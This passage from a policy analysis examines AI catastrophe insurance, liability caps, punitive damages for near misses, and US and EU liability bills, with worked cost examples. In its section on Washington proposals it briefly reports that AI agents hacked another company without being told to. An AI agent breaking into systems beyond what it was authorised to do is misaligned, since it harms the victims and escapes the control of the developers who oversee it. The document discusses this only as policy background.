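If insurers inspect AI developers, governments may decide they don't need their own inspectors. Trout calls this concern "very warranted", though he expects that private and public rules can support each other, as when car insurers pressed for airbags. CSIS adds that insurers answer to their owners and need not consider the public interest. But it notes that insurers' security requirements shaped companies' defences against hackers while Congress was still debating what to do.

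In the most successful cases, the government had already written the technical rules. Michigan's insurers refused to cover tanks that did not meet a federal standard, and nuclear insurers inspect plants that a federal regulator licenses and can close. Frontier AI has no comparable standard, so its insurers would have to invent one. Weil's claim that the government could oversee these insurers without AI expertise is therefore optimistic. To check an insurer's solvency, an official has to judge whether it holds enough money for its likely claims, and those claims depend on how dangerous the models are.

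Insurers might also lobby against stronger liability laws, since these would increase the claims they pay. Trout cites a study of the American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s that found little sign of such influence. But those insurers had many kinds of clients, whereas an AI mutual would belong to the companies whose liability was under debate.

### Would AI repeat the cyber experience?

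Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to fail in the same ways as cyber insurers, which lacked data, relied on questionnaires and did not know which precautions worked. They think the problem may be worse for AI. If a criminal uses a model to find a software flaw and write the attack, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved, so the incident would not appear in anyone's data. They prefer laws that require developers to report risks and incidents, such as California's SB 53.

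Trout replies that cyber insurance has improved. Insurers now scan clients' systems continuously instead of relying only on a yearly form. He also points out that in 2017, when the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of that year's premiums in claims.

The figure shows that insurers charged enough to make a profit, which they can do without preventing any attacks. Trout accepts that crude premiums, based on a company's size and industry, give the company no reason to be more careful. Such premiums can still discourage it from expanding too quickly, because they rise as it does more business. This effect would be small for developers that earn back the premium in a day.

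The two sides partly agree. Trout also supports reporting laws and agrees that a broad duty to insure would do little. In an earlier paper with Kenneth Abraham, Schwarcz accepted that specialised and mutual insurers can be good at preventing losses. A cyber insurer that asked too many questions could lose the client to a competitor, but a developer that had to buy from a single mutual could not switch insurers. Cyber insurance is therefore strong evidence against a broad duty but weaker evidence against Trout's narrow one, although a mutual would still have to find out which precautions work.

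### Is nuclear power a good comparison?

Much of the case for an AI mutual rests on the success of mutual insurance in nuclear power, but most of that success depended on conditions that AI lacks. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor objects to comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons because weapons involve central control, clear physical limits and distinct catastrophic events, and AI does not. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and reply that they are comparing AI with civilian nuclear power stations. But reactors also have physical limits and sudden, recognisable accidents, so much of the criticism still applies.

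An insurer can put a rough upper limit on its loss from a reactor accident because the reactor stays in one place, and engineers can estimate how far its radiation would spread and how many people live within that range. An AI model can run in thousands of places at once, and can spread further if someone copies it. A reactor also changes little over decades, so an inspector's knowledge from last year remains useful, whereas AI developers release new models every few months. Weil would have insurers reassess the developer after each major training run, but they might not learn much about the next model from their experience with the previous one.

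Nuclear utilities also found it easier to cooperate. Most American utilities had regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so they did not lose customers by telling each other about safety problems. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and sharing a safety technique can reveal how a company trains its models. They might share details of incidents with a mutual but would have good reason to hold back anything a competitor could use.

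AI is easier to insure than nuclear power in a few ways. Experts can test a model without endangering a city, and the largest developers have far more money than the utilities that joined the nuclear pool. A developer that has never released a model's weights can also withdraw the model within hours if an accident shows that it is dangerous.

### No American law so far

Searches turned up no American law or bill that would require frontier developers to buy catastrophe insurance. The closest federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026. It would require independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Weil argues that Congress could amend it to require insurance.

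Some state lawmakers have instead sought to limit developers' liability. California's SB 813, which failed this session, would have protected developers from lawsuits if they met a private organisation's standards. A new Connecticut law lets the state approve up to five such organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court without giving it full protection. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a survey of AI laws up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while those that mirrored what developers already did had passed. Compulsory catastrophe cover would go well beyond what developers do now.

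Legislators have required insurance for narrower uses of AI. California requires companies that test driverless cars to show they can pay $5 million in damages. In 2020 the European Parliament called for compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, with compensation of up to €2 million for deaths and injuries. The European Commission left compulsory insurance out of the liability law it proposed in 2022 and abandoned that proposal in 2025.

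## The case for and against capping AI developers' liability

Liability caps and compulsory insurance often come together, as they did for nuclear reactors and oil tankers. In the debate over AI, people use "cap" for three arrangements. The simplest is a maximum sum, like the $75 million Congress set for damages from an offshore oil spill. The second is conditional immunity, under which a firm owes nothing for certain harms if it meets certain conditions. American makers of emergency vaccines have this immunity unless they commit wilful misconduct. The third is an exchange in which the firm's liability is limited to a maximum sum, but it must pay up to that sum without proof of negligence and arrange the money in advance. Reactor owners accepted something close to this.

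An exchange can leave victims with more money than they would get without a cap, while an immunity can leave them with none.

### A cap higher than the firm's assets

Trout's 2024 plan for strict liability, which covers near misses as well as disasters, is an exchange of this kind. A law could define the events it covers by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, or whether a biological weapon or a power grid was involved. The developer could still argue that a victim had failed to limit the damage. Trout places liability on developers because the research he cites finds that they can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost. Users can do less to prevent harm as models act more independently.

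A cap seems to invite carelessness, because the developer pays nothing for harm above it. Trout replies that a firm's assets already limit what it can pay, so a firm that must insure up to a cap well above its assets has more at stake than it would with unlimited liability and no insurance.

This can be tested with the earlier example, in which a firm with $20 billion has a 2% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a $500 million safety measure would cut that chance to 1%. The table assumes that insurers can see whether the firm has taken the measure and that they charge a premium equal to expected claims.

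| Arrangement | What the measure saves the firm | Decision | Expected harm left unpaid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cap, no insurance | $200 million | Refuses | $1.6 billion |
| $40 billion cap, insured in full | $400 million | Refuses | $1.2 billion |
| $60 billion cap, insured in full | $600 million | Accepts | $400 million |
| No cap, insured for $100 billion | $1 billion | Accepts | None |

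Trout's argument holds in this example if the cap is above $50 billion. With a lower cap, the firm refuses the measure even though it is fully insured up to the cap. The insurance is necessary because a $60 billion cap alone would change nothing for a firm that can lose only $20 billion.

The same cap can lead a rich developer to take less care. With no cap, a company with Anthropic's $131 billion could lose the full $100 billion, so it would pay for the $500 million measure and even for one that cost $900 million. Under a $60 billion cap, it would not pay for the $900 million measure, which would save it only $600 million.

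A cap well above Anthropic's assets would have to far exceed $131 billion, but Trout's later research suggests that insurers would hesitate to offer more than about $500 million of catastrophe cover. Even a small developer would need 100 times that amount to reach the $50 billion threshold in the example. Trout's exchange therefore depends on an industry pool or a government insurer that doesn't yet exist.

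Trout also doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful than a $200 billion cap would. He thinks they would run out of useful precautions and do less instead. Suppose a project has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a $50 million precaution would halve that chance. Under a $200 billion cap, the precaution reduces the developer's expected liability by $100 million, so it is worth taking. If no other precaution were available, removing the cap would not make the developer more careful.

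But it may be better for developers to do less. With the precaution, the project costs society $550 million but costs a developer with capped liability only $150 million. If the project earns $300 million, the developer will go ahead and society will be $250 million worse off. Some other precautions, such as delaying a release, are expensive. A delay that cost $300 million and halved the original risk would be worthwhile for a developer liable for the full $1 trillion, but not for one whose liability was capped at $200 billion.

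### Do insurers and developers need a cap?

Trout argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a liability cap. That is true if the law requires developers to insure everything they might owe, but it can instead require a fixed amount of cover and leave liability above that amount unlimited, as Japan did with its nuclear plants. The policy limit already sets the most an insurer can lose on a client. A liability cap protects the developer's own money above that limit, so the insurer does not need the cap.

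The stronger argument for a cap is that companies might leave the industry without one. General Electric was reluctant to stake its whole business on reactors, and two of the three American manufacturers of one childhood vaccine left the market. AI developers have done nothing similar. Anthropic raised more than $81.3 billion in November 2026 with no cap on its liability, after warning investors that its insurance might not cover a catastrophe. Those investors may have assumed that courts would rarely make a developer pay, so their investment doesn't show that they would accept unlimited strict liability.

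Finally, Trout argues that keeping premiums affordable would be justified because AI could benefit many people who never pay the developer. Suppose a project would earn the developer $1.2 billion and give other people $1 billion in benefits, perhaps through faster medical research. With the $500 million measure from the first example, the project would cost society $1.5 billion, including $1 billion of expected harm. Society would gain $700 million, but a developer liable for all the harm would lose $300 million and abandon the project. A $60 billion cap would lower the developer's cost to $1.1 billion, so the developer would go ahead.

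However, the cap would also lead the developer to pursue a project with no benefits for anyone else. The developer would still earn $100 million, but society would be $300 million worse off. As Heyes argued about nuclear power, a government that wants more of an activity can pay for it directly. Here, it could give a grant to the medical project alone.

### The riskiest developers gain most

The formula for the nuclear subsidy multiplies the chance of an accident by the harm above the cap. If an AI developer's liability were capped at $60 billion and an accident would cause $100 billion in harm, the implicit subsidy would be $800 million for a careless developer with a 2% chance of causing the accident and $400 million for a careful one with a 1% chance. Insurers would charge the careless developer $600 million more, but its carelessness would add $1 billion to the expected harm to society.

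A cap, like a lack of assets, also weakens a developer's incentive to limit the size of a disaster, because the developer saves nothing by reducing damage above the cap. Precautions that limit damage from AI might include restricting how many copies of an agent can run at once, or having a tested procedure for shutting a model down worldwide. A developer might still want these precautions to protect its reputation, but liability would give it no reason to pay for them.

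Legislators have often left caps unchanged for decades. Parliament raised the railway fire cap only once between 1905 and 1981, and the American oil spill cap has risen only with inflation. The Price-Anderson cap has kept up better, because Congress raised it substantially and the size of the pool depends on the number of reactors and on inflation.

A fixed cap could become outdated much faster in AI. A cap set by Congress in 2025 at ten times Anthropic's annual revenue would have been about $20 billion. Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A cap could instead rise with a developer's revenue or computing power, although neither measures how much harm its models could do.

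### Punitive damages for disasters too large to compensate

Ordinary damages can't deter a disaster so severe that nobody would be left to bring a claim or pay it. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) therefore proposes punitive damages for near misses. The reasoning resembles Shavell's formula for harms that escape liability, but here the uncompensated harm is a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

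If U is the harm from the disaster, q its yearly probability and p the yearly probability of a smaller accident that reveals the danger, the punitive damages should be

D = q × U / p

Suppose a developer has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster, an expected cost of $1 billion a year. It also has a 10% chance each year of causing a $50 million accident that reveals the larger risk. To make the developer bear the disaster's expected cost, a court would have to add $10 billion to the award for the smaller accident. A $5 billion liability cap would prevent this, so Weil's approach conflicts with a low cap.

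American law is a serious obstacle to Weil's proposal. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. The award in the example is 200 times the harm. An award of nine times the harm would be $450 million, less than a twentieth of the intended sum. The Court has allowed juries to consider harm that nearly happened to the person suing, but in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it ruled that juries may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, who would include most of the potential victims of an AI disaster.

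The calculation also depends on probabilities that nobody knows. So does Trout's proposed fee on training runs, though developers would pay that fee before anything went wrong. Some dangerous systems might cause a major accident without causing a smaller one first. A developer that expected a $10 billion judgment after a near miss would also have a strong reason to hide the near miss.

### Immunity without a fund in Illinois

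Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham filed in February 2026, was the clearest recent attempt to give AI developers immunity. It would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms". *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) lists these as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, at least $1 billion in property damage, or the use of AI to develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The bill covered models trained with more than $100 million worth of computing.

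The Illinois General Assembly's official summary, *SB3444* (2026), lists two conditions. The developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and it must have published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The developer could also meet the publication requirement by accepting the European Union's safety rules or making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

Under the bill, a merely negligent developer would have owed nothing for a critical harm. A developer whose carelessness caused $900 million of property damage could have owed the full amount, but if the damage had reached $1.1 billion, it could have owed nothing. Under Price-Anderson, by contrast, more money becomes available as the damage grows.

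OpenAI supported the bill, saying that the approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, testified against inconsistent state requirements and in favour of a federal framework. Anthropic opposed the bill, and its spokesman Cesar Fernandez said that transparency legislation should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Fortune, 2026).

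Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) calls immunity a "carrot" that governments can offer in return for outside audits and disclosure. The argument for this trade is reasonable because, in principle, companies will be more open about their practices if plaintiffs can't use the information against them. Experience with cyber insurance supports this, since some lawyers avoid recording which safeguards a hacked company had in place.

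Illinois soon required more disclosure without granting immunity. SB 3444 failed, according to the law firm Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers bills up to August. In July the governor signed SB 315, which requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Steptoe mentions no protection from lawsuits in return. Developers who can still be sued may write more guarded reports.

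SB 3444 also compares badly with past limits on liability, which came with funds to compensate injured people. Reactor owners had to finance a pool, and vaccine buyers pay a tax that supports a compensation fund. Even the emergency vaccine law created a fund, though it has accepted few COVID-19 claims. Under SB 3444, developers would have published documents about safety, but people injured in an AI disaster would have had no new source of compensation.

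### Strict liability without a cap or insurance

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill, uses similar damage thresholds to reach the opposite result. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, offered it to state legislatures in July 2026. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for a catastrophe that killed at least 100 people, seriously injured or sickened 500, caused more than $1 billion of property damage, or caused major disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that the AI had acted on its own.

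If several frontier developers helped build the model, their liability would be joint and several, as it is for polluters under the Superfund law. Businesses that only use or resell a model would not be liable under the Act, and developers could not use contracts to make them pay. But victims could still sue those businesses under other laws, so the Act, unlike Price-Anderson, would not channel every claim to the developer.

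The bill also covers some harms that build up gradually. It counts deaths and injuries that occur within 12 months across all of one developer's models, and it gives victims six years to sue after discovering their injuries. A chatbot that contributed to 100 suicides in a year could therefore qualify, but a product that caused 50 deaths a year for 30 years, or 1,500 in total, would never reach the threshold.

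Like Japan's nuclear law, the bill sets no cap on damages, but Japan required some insurance and the bill does not. A firm with $20 billion would still refuse the $500 million safety measure in the example, because the bill would increase what the firm owed without increasing what it could pay. Victims would no longer have to prove negligence, which would help them most against developers that are already rich.

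A model bill has no legal effect until a legislature adopts it, and the idea has had little success so far. Steptoe lists a New York bill, the Understanding Artificial Intelligence Responsibility Act, that would have made developers strictly liable for certain injuries but failed.

### Proposals in Washington

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September 2026 that Congress should not give AI companies "a blank check on liability". He argued that making them liable for what they build is the best way to ensure safety. Bracken (2026) reports in *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* that Bessent said the developers were asking for an exemption in return for slowing down.

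The request seems to have been narrower than that. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed slowing AI development and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He was probably asking for relief from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Such relief would not have limited what accident victims could claim. Bessent's description fits OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill better. His statement clearly shows his own position, but only Congress can pass an exemption.

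Several members of Congress want to increase developers' liability. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). He introduced it with Chris Murphy, a Democrat (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 1 October 2026). The bill covers civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents.

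The criminal part deals with a gap in existing law. To convict someone under the main federal hacking statute, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) explains that this knowledge is hard to prove when nobody at the developer told the agent to break in. A lawyer he interviewed argued that after several such incidents, developers can no longer say they didn't know it could happen.

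The civil part of Hawley's bill could help victims less than it seems to. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, and negligence may already be enough to win an ordinary lawsuit. The bill would clearly help victims if it added to existing claims, but if it replaced them, it would protect careless developers, much as SB 3444 would have done. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at Hawley's hearing, urged Congress to adopt strict liability instead.

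Senator Josh Hawley's earlier bill with the Democrat Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would treat AI systems as products, according to his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. A summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee lists defective design and failure to warn among the grounds for suing. The bill would let private parties, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General bring claims. Wu (2026) reported in October, in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had drafted another bill, the CLAIM Act, to make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

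Congress could also reduce liability without setting a cap by overriding the state laws under which most accident victims sue. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on developers but override state AI laws. A federal duty of care would help victims only if they could sue developers who breached it or keep their claims under state law.

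An earlier Senate draft from March, the Trump America AI Act, would also impose liability and a duty of care. It would override certain state AI rules but let states provide greater protection (Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026)). The law firm says the draft may also leave substantial room for general state laws, such as those on consumer protection.

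In its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, Anthropic asks Congress to leave in place state common-law claims, which are based on judge-made rules such as negligence. It also opposes giving a developer immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability for complying with federal rules. In October a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices leaked. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the company's head of federal affairs said the draft preserved state common law on liability. Mowshowitz criticised it for overriding too much other state law in exchange for a federal standard he considered weak.

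Anthropic's position would keep existing claims available but not make them easier to win. The framework would require developers to run safety tests and undergo outside evaluation, but it would not impose strict liability or require insurance. Keeping state negligence law would therefore cost a developer less than the Future of Life Institute's bill, especially while courts have settled so little about how negligence law applies to AI.

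In September, AI executives signed a safety commitment at the White House. It describes controls and audits that companies should adopt and says each company is responsible for developing its technology safely. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but victims cannot use a moral commitment to collect damages.

### Europe's new rules abolish national caps

The European Union has moved away from caps. Its 1985 law on defective products let each country cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect, as long as the cap was at least 70 million ecus, the predecessor of the euro. Germany adopted a cap, which was later €85 million. If a defective product injured 1,000 people who were each owed €200,000, their damages would total €200 million, and under that cap each would receive 42.5% of what they were owed.

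The Product Liability Directive of 2024 removes this option for products, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Neither a contract nor a national law may limit what an injured person can claim under the directive. Because frontier developers release new models every few months, the directive should soon cover many of the models in use.

Victims still have to prove that the product was defective and caused their injury, but a court can presume a defect if the developer refuses to disclose relevant evidence. The developer owes the victim just as much if an attacker exploited the defect to cause the harm. Claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on sale, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

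Under the directive, developers can still avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, though individual countries may restrict this defence. The defence could matter a great deal for AI, because developers often can't explain why their models behave as they do. The directive also excludes businesses' losses, so a shop that lost sales when an AI agent shut down a payment network could not claim under it.

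The new directive does not require developers to carry insurance. If a developer is insolvent or no longer exists, EU countries may choose to set up a compensation scheme for its victims, preferably without public money.
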